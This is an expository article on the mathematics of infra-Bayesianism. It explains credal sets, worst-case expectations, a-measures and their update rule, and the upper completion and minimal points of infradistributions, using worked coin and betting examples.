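# Infradistributions: convex sets of a-measures and their dual expectation functionals

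## Uncertainty described by a set of probability distributions

An infradistribution is a generalised probability distribution. An ordinary distribution assigns one probability to every event, but an infradistribution may leave many of these probabilities open and fixes only the minimum expected value of each reward function. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, have developed the idea since 2020 as the mathematical basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Credal sets are easier to picture than infradistributions and already have many of their unusual features.

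### Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from "unmeasurable uncertainty", where they are not, now called Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in 1961 with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Asked for the probability of red, an observer might well answer "one half", but so would somebody who had counted fifty balls of each colour, so that number does not distinguish the two. Under Knightian uncertainty the observer keeps every proportion open and assigns no probability, which is different from assigning one tentatively. If she then learns that at most 25 of the balls are red, she rules out proportions of red above a quarter and remains just as ignorant about the rest.

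Kosoy and Appel came to this old idea through a problem in learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. If the true environment is on the list with a weight above zero, the learner's predictions provably come to match what happens; if it is not, there is no general guarantee. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, this learner gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the flips run 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and gives the next head a probability of 6/9, or two thirds, but the next eight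 flips are all tails. After 31 flips the forecast is two thirds again, just before 32 tails, and it never settles down. Adding this sequence to the list would fix this case, but an agent cannot list every possible environment, because the world contains processes more complex than any the agent can compute, and the agent is itself part of that world.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used in place of a single distribution. A set is convex if, whenever it contains two points, it also contains every mixture of them. The coin biases between 0 and 0.25 form a convex set. Adding the biases between 0.75 and 1 makes the set non-convex, because an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which lies in neither interval. A set is closed if it contains its limit points, as the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 does when it includes its endpoints. Credal sets are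 also used outside infra-Bayesianism. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), for instance, uses them for machine-learning systems whose data may come from a different distribution after training, and infers the credal set from several training sets.

A credal set can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In a March 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. The credal set contains every distribution that assigns this hypothesis probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could produce.

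Filan asked why one should not stay Bayesian and put a prior over the members of the set. Kosoy replied that a prior over distributions averages out to a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. For example, an average that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips assigns probability 1 to about half of them being 1 in the long run, which is false if all of them are 1. The set makes no such prediction. Kosoy's agent still has an ordinary prior over many credal sets, which it holds as rival hypotheses, but it does not weigh the distributions inside any one set against each other.

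### Evaluation by the worst case

A credal set does not assign weights to its distributions, so one cannot average over them. Infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case instead. Let a test function f be a bounded continuous function on the outcomes, interpreted as the reward for each outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes, every function on them is bounded and continuous. The worst-case expectation h(f) is the smallest expected value of f over all the distributions in the set. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa personify whatever picks the worst distribution as "Murphy".

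Take a coin whose chance of heads, p, lies somewhere in [0.3, 0.6]. If f pays x on heads and y on tails, its expected value is px + (1 − p)y. As p varies this traces a straight line, so the minimum is always at one end of the interval:

h(f) = min(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.6x + 0.4y).

| Reward on (heads, tails) | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Expected value at p = 0.6 | Worst case h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a bet on heads | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
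| (0, 1), a bet on tails | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1), both bets together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), half of each bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two bets are worth 0.3 and 0.4 separately, and 1 together. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the separate values would add up to the combined value. Here they do not, because each bet has a different worst-case coin, but someone holding both bets faces a single coin. The gap, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, equals the width of the interval, so it is zero when the interval is a single point.

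So h is concave but not linear. Concavity means that the value of a mixture is never less than the mixture of the values; in the last row, 0.5 is at least (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. The function h is concave for every credal set because, under a distribution P that is worst for the mixture, f has expected value at least h(f), g has expected value at least h(g), and expected value is linear.

The worst-case values in the table would be the same if only two coins were possible, one with p = 0.3 and one with p = 0.6. This is true for any other rewards too, so filling in the interval between 0.3 and 0.6 changes no worst-case value. This is why one may require the sets to be closed and convex. In general, a larger set is less informative, and its worst-case values are lower or the same. For example, if p could lie anywhere in [0, 1], then h(f) would be the smaller of x and y, and both bets would be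 worth 0.

An agent can also use the worst case to make decisions, by choosing the option with the highest worst-case expectation. Gelb illustrates this rule with a bet against Omega, a very good predictor. Two yes-no questions each have an even chance of the answer yes, independently of each other. Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player can answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

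Bob, a Bayesian, holds a single joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, and assumes that his bet influences neither. Given the question asked, one of the two replies must have a probability of at least one half, so Bob expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 by betting. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens one time in four, so his actual average is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round. Gelb's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, holds the set of all joint distributions that Bob might have held. However she plans to answer, under some distribution in the set, Omega chooses against her. Betting therefore has a worst-case value of −$0.475 and declining has a value of 0, so she declines.

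Ingrid's refusal depends on her having no private source of randomness. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, she would be right half the time under every distribution in her set, and betting would be worth 5 cents. Diffractor and Vanessa work with deterministic policies partly because a randomised policy requires random bits that nothing else in the environment can read, and they do not want to assume such bits are available.

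### The mathematical vocabulary

A *measure* spreads a non-negative amount of mass over the outcomes. Unlike a probability distribution, its total need not be 1. Putting 0.2 on heads and 0.3 on tails gives a measure with total mass 0.5. A *signed measure* may have negative mass in places. For example, subtracting the distribution (0.3, 0.7) from (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.3, −0.3). The *integral* m(f) of a test function f against a measure m is the sum of the rewards given by f, each multiplied by the mass at its outcome. For the measure (0.2, 0.3) and a reward of 1 on heads and 0.5 on tails, m(f) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. When m is a probability distribution, m(f) is the expected value of f.

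A *functional* is a function that takes a function as input and returns a number. For a fixed m, the map from f to m(f) is a linear functional, while the coin's h is a concave one. A *cone* is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every nonnegative multiple of each member. The measures on the two sides of a coin form a cone, the upper right quarter of the plane. The probability distributions do not form a cone, because doubling one gives a total mass of 2.

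A function is *Lipschitz* if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. That multiple is called its Lipschitz constant. If two test functions differ by at most 0.1 at every outcome, their expected values differ by at most 0.1 under every distribution, and so do their worst-case expected values. The coin's h is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. Going from 0 to 0.0001 changes the square root by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero.

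When there are infinitely many outcomes, we also have to define what it means for distributions to be close. A sequence of distributions *converges weakly* to μ if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its expected value under μ. For example, if the first distribution puts all its probability on 0.9, the second on 0.99, the third on 0.999, and so on, the sequence converges weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on 1. Total variation distance is stricter because it compares the probabilities of every event. Under it, every distribution in the sequence is at the maximum distance from the limit, because none gives the point 1 any probability. Weak convergence suits a learner better because two environments that agree for a million steps and then differ count as close, and the later they first differ, the closer they are.

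A metric space (a space with a notion of distance) is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval [0, 1] and the space of infinite bit strings are compact. The integers are not, since no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Over a compact space, some distribution in the credal set always gives the smallest expected value. A *Polish space* is one that has a countable dense subset and can be described by a complete metric. A countable dense subset is a list of points that come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A metric is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The real line is Polish, with the fractions as its countable dense subset, and so is every compact metric space. Polish spaces also include the integers, but a set of distributions on the integers can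 contain sequences whose probability drifts off to infinity, so the theory needs an extra condition to prevent this.

### How the theory developed

Kosoy and Appel published their introduction to infra-Bayesianism on 26 August 2020, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. They had been working for five months. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the text and fleshed out the proofs. Two technical posts followed the next day. The first developed the mathematics for compact spaces and rewards between 0 and 1, and the second applied it to decision theory.

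Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel built on imprecise probability, an existing field that already used sets of distributions, and whose lower previsions are worst-case expectations. They connected it with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting for reward, and generalised it because of a problem with updating. If an agent updates each distribution in a credal set (a set of probability distributions) separately after an observation, it can end up preferring an action that its own earlier plan ruled out. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel attached extra data to each distribution, which turns it into an a-measure.

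On 16 December 2020 Appel posted a much longer sequel, again joint work, which allowed any bounded continuous test function, including negative rewards, and replaced compact spaces with Polish ones. In 2022 Appel reported that the sequel's proof of the link between sets and functionals had used the wrong notion of convergence for test functions, an error that matters only on non-compact spaces. He repaired the theorem with a continuity condition and replaced the December account of distances between infradistributions.

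Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published in five parts between May and December 2025, starts again from credal sets and goes beyond them only in its last part. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend it to beginners in a note at the top of their introduction. They describe the notation of the 2020 posts as obsolete, though some results in those posts appear nowhere else.

Gelb and the 2020 work use different names for the same objects. The 2020 "crisp infradistributions" are Gelb's credal sets, and "belief functions" are now "causal laws". The change from reward to loss is the most likely to cause errors. Gelb's agent minimises a loss, so its worst case is the largest expected value and the functional is convex. For the coin whose probability of heads lies in [0.3, 0.6], a reward of 1 on heads has a worst-case expected value of 0.3, while a loss of 1 on heads has a worst-case expected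 value of 0.6.

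## A-measures: distributions with a scale and an offset

An a-measure (short for *affine measure*) is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number of at least 0. The value it assigns to a test function f is m(f) + b, where b does not depend on f. For example, the reward of 1 on heads and 0.5 on tails has integral 0.35 under the coin measure (0.2, 0.3), so with b = 0.1 its value is 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45.

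Every nonzero measure is a positive multiple of a probability distribution μ, so one can also write the a-measure as (λμ, b), where λ is its scale and b is its offset. In the coin example, λ = 0.5, μ = (0.4, 0.6) and b = 0.1. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with scale 1 and offset 0. If the scale is 0, every reward function has the same value, b.

Kosoy explained to Filan that the scale λ is the probability the agent gave in advance to ending up where it now is, and the offset b is the reward it expected from the situations that did not come about. That reward no longer depends on anything the agent does. The worst-case expectation of f over a set of a-measures is the smallest value of m(f) + b in the set. A credal set is the special case in which every member has scale 1 and offset 0. Credal sets work well enough until the agent observes something, and the scale and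 offset come from trying to condition them on the observation.

### Conditioning each distribution separately

Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the credal set consists of

μ1 = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and μ2 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)

together with all their mixtures. (The outcome b has nothing to do with the offset b, so in this example the offset goes by its name.) The agent will learn whether c has happened. If it has, the agent receives 1 and the game is over. If not, the agent must bet on a or on b, and receives 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. Before the game it can compare the two plans.

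| Plan if c does not happen | Reward on (a, b, c) | Expected value under μ1 | Expected value under μ2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a | (1, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bet on b | (0, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent plans to bet on a, then learns "not c". The obvious way to update is to condition each distribution by Bayes' rule. μ1 gives "not c" a probability of 0.5 and becomes (0.2, 0.8) on a and b. μ2 gives it 0.8 and becomes (0.75, 0.25). The worst case is now 0.2 for the bet on a and 0.25 for the bet on b, so the agent switches to b.

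The observation does not justify this change, because the plan already covered this case. An agent that always switches follows a policy it valued at 0.4 when it could have had 0.6. Decision theorists call such behaviour dynamically inconsistent. It arises because μ1, the worse distribution for a bet on a, also makes c likely, and c pays 1. Before the observation, this payment raised the expected payoff under μ1, but conditioning removes it from the calculation.

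The rule that fails here is usually called full Bayesian updating. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about choice and lists Fagin and Halpern, Wasserman and Kadane, and Jaffray among those who proposed it in the early 1990s. The same paper names one other rule with comparably wide support, the Dempster–Shafer rule, which applies when the uncertainty takes the form of a belief function. A closely related rule for credal sets, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability and conditions those. Here it keeps only μ2 and values the bets at 0.75 and 0.25, which agrees with the plan.

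That agreement is a coincidence, however. If c pays 0 instead, the prior worst cases are 0.1 for the bet on a and 0.2 for the bet on b, so the agent should plan to bet on b, but maximum-likelihood updating still recommends a. The credal set and the observation are the same in both games, so an update rule that is right in both must also use the reward at c.

### Recovering the scale and the offset

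The expected value of a plan under a single distribution μ splits into two parts:

μ(not c) × (expected reward given "not c") + μ(c) × (reward at c).

Bayes' rule keeps the expected reward given "not c" but drops the probability of "not c", which multiplies it, and the contribution of c to the expected reward, which is added to it. Under a single distribution, both are the same for every bet, so dropping them doesn't change how the bets rank. Across a set of distributions, they differ, so they affect which distribution is the worst.

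We can keep the factor μ(not c) by deleting the mass at c without dividing by what remains, which turns the two distributions into the measures (0.1, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2). This matters even when c pays 0. Suppose the agent chooses between a bet that pays 0.9 on a and a bet that pays 0.6 on b. Before the observation, the worst-case expected payoffs are 0.09 and 0.12, so the agent prefers the bet on b. Full Bayesian updating gives 0.18 and 0.15, so the agent switches to the bet on a. The undivided measures give 0.09 and 0.12 again. Their total masses, 0.5 and 0.8, are the probabilities that the two distributions assigned to the observation.

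In the original game, where c pays 1, the undivided measures are not enough. They value the bet on a at 0.1 and the bet on b at 0.2, which is still the wrong way round. What is missing is the reward at c, worth 0.5 × 1 under μ1 and 0.2 × 1 under μ2. Adding it as an offset gives two a-measures, written here as (mass on a, mass on b; offset):

(0.1, 0.4; 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2; 0.2).

The bet on a is worth 0.6 under the a-measure from μ1 and 0.8 under the one from μ2. The bet on b is worth 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. These values match the table, so the worst cases are again 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b.

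Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the offset with a case in which the scale does not help. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it receives 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but after heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. The coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so their scales are equal. After conditioning, either answer might earn 1 or 0, so the two seem equally good.

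Suppose the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. That branch then adds an offset of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these offsets, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails". If the agent would instead have mistakenly said "heads" on the tails branch, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. The worst case is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent should say "heads". The right action after an observation therefore depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation.

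### The update rule

The general rule takes a set H of a-measures and two functions. The likelihood L gives the probability of making the observation at each outcome. The off-event reward g gives the reward the agent receives at each outcome if it does not make the observation. In the example, L is 1 on a and b and 0 on c, so only the value of g at c matters. The update has four steps.

1. Cut m down to L·m, the measure whose mass at each outcome is the old mass times L.
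2. Add m((1 − L)g), the expected reward from not making the observation, to the offset.
3. Find z, the smallest value that the resulting set gives to the constant function 0, and subtract it from every offset.
4. Divide both components by P, the smallest value that the set gave to the constant function 1 after step 2, minus z.

In one line,

(m, b) ↦ (1/P) · (L·m, b + m((1 − L)g) − z).

For g = 1, the raw update (steps 1 and 2) gave the a-measures (0.1, 0.4; 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2; 0.2). The constant 0 has values 0.5 and 0.2 under these, so z = 0.2. The constant 1 has value 1 under both, so P = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Rescaling first subtracts z from the offsets, which gives (0.1, 0.4; 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2; 0), and then divides by 0.8, which gives the last row of the table below. The other rows repeat the calculation for games in which c pays 0 or 0.5.

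| Reward g at c | z | P | A-measure from μ1 | A-measure from μ2 | Prior value of betting on a, on b | Updated value of betting on a, on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.8; 0) | (1.2, 0.4; 0) | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | (0.154, 0.615; 0.231) | (0.923, 0.308; 0) | 0.35, 0.3 | 0.385, 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.125, 0.5; 0.375) | (0.75, 0.25; 0) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.25 |

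In every row the agent prefers the same bet after the observation as before it. The preference changes from b to a when the reward at c passes one third, and the updated set changes with it, whereas an agent using full Bayesian updating prefers b throughout. Each updated value is the prior value minus z, divided by P; for instance, (0.35 − 0.1)/0.65 = 0.385. z and P are the same for all bets and P is positive, so updating cannot change the order of the bets. This holds for any H, L and g for which P is above zero, so long as g is the reward the agent would have received. An agent that used g = 0 in a game where the reward at c is 1 would bet on b and be inconsistent again.

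The two a-measures in each row are the corners of the updated set. Their mixtures also belong to the set, and all of these points are minimal, meaning roughly that none is another member plus something that can only raise values. The update sends mixtures to mixtures, so it creates no new corners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, which stores only the corners and updates them one by one. For g, the program uses the agent's own reward function, extended to the histories that the observation has ruled out.

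After rescaling, λ is no longer a probability. In the row for g = 0, the a-measure from μ2 has a scale of 1.6. Rescaling preserves the ratio between the scales, since 1 to 1.6 is the same as 0.5 to 0.8. All offsets are 0 when g = 0 (the homogeneous form), and scale and offset add up to 1 when g = 1 (the cohomogeneous form). Neither holds for g between 0 and 1.

The choice of g also affects which distribution gives the worst case. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 on both a and b. With g = 0, the value is 0.5 under the a-measure from μ1 and 0.8 under the one from μ2, so μ1 gives the worst case, although it assigned the observation the lower probability. Since c gives no reward, the worst case is the one in which the agent was unlikely to reach this point. With g = 1, the values are 0.6875 and 0.5, so μ2 gives the worst case. Here c gives the maximum reward, and the worst case is the one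 in which the agent was likely to miss out on it.

None of this makes a difference for a single distribution. If we start from μ1 alone, z is 0.5g and P is 0.5 for every g, and the update returns (0.2, 0.8; 0), the ordinary conditional distribution. Aryal and colleagues checked this by simulating an agent with a single a-measure and a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits (games of repeated choice between two levers with unknown odds). The two agents' results were identical.

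The likelihood can also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a sensor always reports "not c" when c has not happened, and mistakenly reports it one time in five when c has happened. Then L = (1, 1, 0.2). With g = 1, the raw update turns μ1 into masses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 with an offset of 0.4, and μ2 into masses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.04 with an offset of 0.16. Some mass stays on c because the sensor may be wrong. Intermediate values are also needed on spaces such as the real line, because test functions must be continuous and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of an interval is discontinuous.

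Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent update in 1993, before a-measures were introduced. Their version represents beliefs only as preferences over actions. To compare two actions after an observation, the agent asks which was better in advance, assuming both give the same fixed reward in cases where the observation does not occur. A-measures give the agent an object it can store and update again.

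### When the rescaling fails

The last step divides by P, which may be 0. P is the difference between the worst-case values of the constants 1 and 0, so it measures how much the payoff after the observation can still change the worst-case value. For a credal set, P is the lowest probability that any member gives the observation if g = 0 and the highest if g = 1, which is why the table has 0.5 in one row and 0.8 in another.

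Suppose the example also includes a distribution μ3 = (0, 0, 1), which puts all its probability on c, and that c pays 0. After "not c", the raw update turns μ3 into (0, 0; 0), under which every bet is worth 0. The constants 1 and 0 then both have a worst-case value of 0, so P = 0. Every reward function between the two constants is also worth 0, so all bets tie. In general, P is 0 exactly when the updated set has a single minimal point of the form (0, b), meaning that no mass remains and the agent gets b whatever it does.

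Bayes' rule breaks down in a similar way on an event of probability zero, because there is no mass to scale up. But a Bayesian who spread some probability over μ1, μ2 and μ3 could still condition on "not c", because μ1 and μ2 give it positive probability. Here a single distribution that excludes the observation can stop the update, depending on the reward. If c pays 1, the raw update turns μ3 into (0, 0; 1), which values every bet at 1, the highest possible value, so μ3 never sets the worst case. Then z = 0.2 and P = 0.8 as before, and the agent prefers the bet on a. With g = 1, the update fails only if every distribution in the set excludes the observation.

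The failure does not remove any preference the agent had. When c yields 0 and μ3 is in the set, both plans already had a worst case of 0 before the game began. An agent with several hypotheses, each with its own set, can keep using the others.

### Other rules for choosing

All of this assumes that the agent judges a plan by its worst case, which is only one way of choosing under Knightian uncertainty. Hurwicz's rule scores each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Savage's minimax regret rule measures how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each distribution, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

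The rules disagree in the game where c pays 0. The bet on a has expected value 0.1 under μ1 and 0.6 under μ2, and the bet on b has 0.4 and 0.2. The worst-case rule favours b, by 0.2 to 0.1. Hurwicz's rule with equal weights favours a, by 0.35 to 0.3. Minimax regret also favours a, since the bet on a falls short of the other bet by at most 0.3, and the bet on b can fall short by 0.4.

The agent needs the scale under any of these rules. With full Bayesian updating, minimax regret compares losses of 0.6 and 0.5 and switches to b. If the measures are not normalized, the losses stay at 0.3 and 0.4, and the preference does not change. Minimax regret does not need the offset, because the reward at c is the same for both bets and cancels. Hurwicz's rule needs both the scale and the offset. With both, it is also consistent, because updating without normalizing preserves the expected value of each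 plan under each distribution. The theory becomes specific to the worst-case rule later, when it treats two sets as equal if their worst cases agree.

Kosoy defends that commitment on the grounds that it yields guarantees. If an agent can learn a class of hypotheses, and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least the worst-case value under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. She adds that minimax regret reduces to worst-case evaluation if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. The offset makes this reduction possible. In the game where c pays 0, the best available bet is worth 0.4 under μ1 and 0.6 under μ2, so μ1 gets an offset of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and μ2 gets an offset of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The worst cases become 0.7 for the bet on a and 0.6 for the bet on b, which are 1 minus each bet's largest loss. The drawback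 is that such a set no longer describes only the world, because it has to change whenever the available bets do.

How much reward the worst-case rule loses depends on how often the feared case occurs. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one of two levers gives a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds that lever sometimes loses 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret (the expected reward lost compared with the best policy) was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that chose greedily did equally well if its prior was right, but its median regret was about 610 if it believed that only 1% of worlds were risky. When 1% of worlds were risky, the Bayesian agent with that belief had a median regret of 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

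## Which sets of a-measures count as infradistributions

Two different sets of a-measures can give every reward function the same worst-case expectation. For example, the pair of coins with p = 0.3 and p = 0.6 has the same worst-case expectations as the whole interval between them. Diffractor and Vanessa wanted such "secretly equivalent" sets to count as one hypothesis, so that any two distinct hypotheses would differ in some worst-case expectation. They start with any set B and add every point that leaves all the worst-case expectations unchanged, which turns equivalent sets into the same set. B needs at least one member, because an empty set has no worst case.

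The range of the rewards determines which points one may add. Kosoy and Appel's August 2020 definition limits rewards to between 0 and 1, but their December definition does not.

### Limits and mixtures

Suppose B contains the coins whose chance of heads is strictly between 0.3 and 0.6. A reward of 1 on heads has an expected value above 0.3 under every coin in B, but some coins bring it as close to 0.3 as we like. The worst-case expectation is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of these values, which is 0.3. Adding the coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.3 does not change it.

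Adding limits to B never changes the infimum. If the a-measures (m₁, b₁), (m₂, b₂), … converge to (m, b), then the values they give f converge to m(f) + b by the definition of weak convergence, so the limit's value cannot be below the infimum. Adding mixtures doesn't change the infimum either, as we saw when we filled in the interval between the two coins. So we can assume that B is closed and convex.

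### Upper completion

We can also add points whose value is at least as high as an existing member's on every reward function. For example, starting from (0.3, 0.7; 0), where the entries are the masses on heads and tails followed by the offset, we can raise the offset or put more mass on heads. Neither change lowers any value, because rewards are never negative. In general, we can add any point that is the sum of a member of B and an a-measure.

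Other safe points are not of this form. Let δ be the distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome x. Then

(δ, 0) + (−½δ, ½) = (½δ, ½).

The a-measure (δ, 0) gives f the value f(x), and (½δ, ½) gives it ½f(x) + ½. If f(x) = 0.4, these are 0.4 and 0.7. Since f(x) is at most 1, the second value is never lower than the first, so including (½δ, ½) in a set that contains (δ, 0) doesn't change the set's minimum for any f. But adding an a-measure to (δ, 0) cannot produce (½δ, ½), because adding an a-measure never reduces the mass. Adding the pair (−½δ, ½) does produce it, by removing half the mass and adding an offset of ½, which is the most the removed mass could have contributed.

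A pair (m, b), where m is a signed measure, is safe to add exactly when m(f) + b is nonnegative for every reward function f between 0 and 1. The value m(f) is lowest when f is 1 wherever m is negative and 0 everywhere else, which continuous functions can approximate as closely as we like. This lowest value is −n, where n is the total negative mass of m. The condition is therefore b ≥ n, and a pair that meets it is called an sa-measure. For example, (0.3, −0.2; 0.2) is an sa-measure, but (0.3, −0.2; 0.1) is not, because its value is −0.1 when the reward is 1 on tails and 0 on heads.

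Every sa-measure is an a-measure plus an exchange of mass for an equal offset. For instance,

(0.3, −0.2; 0.25) = (0.3, 0; 0.05) + (0, −0.2; 0.2).

The upper completion of B is the set of all sums of a member of B and an sa-measure. The sa-measures form a closed cone, and if B is closed and convex, so is its upper completion.

For a closed convex B, upper completion adds every point that is safe to add. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a new point might score above one member of B on some rewards and above a different member on others. Take the coins with p between 0.3 and 0.6, and the a-measure (0.4, 0.5; 0.1). It values a bet on heads at 0.5 and a bet on tails at 0.6. The coin with p = 0.3 gives less for heads (0.3) but more for tails (0.7), while the coin with p = 0.6 gives more for heads (0.6) and less for tails (0.4). So neither coin scores at or below the new point on both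 bets. But the coin with p = 0.45 does so on every reward function, since

(0.4, 0.5; 0.1) = (0.45, 0.55; 0) + (−0.05, −0.05; 0.1),

and the last term is an sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel prove that such a member always exists in a closed convex set. By contrast, (0.4, 0.4; 0.1) is not safe to add. It values a reward of 1 on both sides at 0.9, and every coin values it at 1.

### Why different sets must disagree

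The proof uses positive functionals on the sa-measures, which are continuous linear functions of the pair (m, b) that are never negative on an sa-measure. For every continuous function f with values in [0, 1], m(f) + b is a positive functional. Conversely, it is a theorem that every positive functional has the form c(m(f) + b) for some such f and some c ≥ 0.

We can recover c and f from φ. Let c = φ(0, 1), and suppose first that c is positive. Let δₓ be the probability distribution concentrated at x, and define f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c. Then f(x) ≥ 0 because (δₓ, 0) is an sa-measure. The pair (−δₓ, 1) is also an sa-measure, so φ(0, 1) − φ(δₓ, 0) ≥ 0, which gives f(x) ≤ 1. The continuity of φ makes f continuous, and linearity and continuity extend the formula φ(δₓ, 0) = c·f(x) from point masses to all signed measures.

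Suppose c = 0, and let m be any measure. For a large enough b, (−m, b) is an sa-measure, so −φ(m, 0) ≥ 0. But φ(m, 0) ≥ 0 also, so φ(m, 0) = 0 for every m, and φ is zero everywhere.

Let A and B be two different closed, convex, upper-complete sets, and suppose that A contains a point M that B does not. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating convex sets, there is a continuous linear φ whose value at M is strictly below its infimum over B. This φ cannot be negative on any sa-measure. If it were, we could add larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure to a member of B. The sums would stay in B, because B is upper-complete, and φ would eventually fall below its value at M. So φ is a positive functional, which makes it a positive multiple of m(f) + b for some f between 0 and 1. That f has a lower worst-case expectation over A than over B.

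Two such sets with the same worst-case expectations are therefore the same set, as Kosoy and Appel wanted. The same argument shows that upper completion includes every safe point. They call these theorems fairly elementary and expect that convex analysts have already proved more general versions.

### Minimal points

A member of B is a minimal point if it is not the sum of another member of B and an sa-measure, which means that upper completion could not have added it.

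The update in the previous example shows how a point can fail to be minimal. When c paid 1, the distribution that put all its probability on c became (0, 0; 1) and never set the worst case. The reason is that

(0, 0; 1) = (0.1, 0.4; 0.5) + (−0.1, −0.4; 0.5).

So (0, 0; 1) is the a-measure from μ1 with all its mass exchanged for offset, and it is not minimal.

In a credal set, every distribution is minimal. The difference between two distinct coins, such as (0.1, −0.1; 0), has negative mass and no offset to compensate for it. The coin with p = 0.45 is therefore minimal in the set of coins with p from 0.3 to 0.6, although the two end coins alone determine all the worst-case expectations. The minimal points always determine the expectations, but some may be redundant.

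They are enough because every point of a nonempty closed set B lies above a minimal point, meaning that it equals the minimal point plus an sa-measure, possibly zero. To prove this, take a point M of B with offset b and consider all the points of B below it. These points have offsets of at most b, because an sa-measure never has a negative offset. Their negative mass is therefore also at most b, and their positive mass is bounded as well. On a compact space these bounds make the collection compact, so every descending chain of its points has a lower bound in B. Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, then gives a minimal point below M.

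The worst-case expectation over B therefore equals the worst-case expectation over its minimal points. Completing the minimal points of a closed convex set also gives the same result as completing the whole set, so the minimal points uniquely determine a hypothesis.

### The remaining conditions in the August definition

Upper completion always adds signed measures. For example, (0.3, 0.7; 0) + (−1, 0; 1) = (−0.7, 0.7; 1). Diffractor and Vanessa compare them to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which occur in intermediate steps but not in final results. The August definition keeps signed measures out of the results by requiring every minimal point to be an a-measure.

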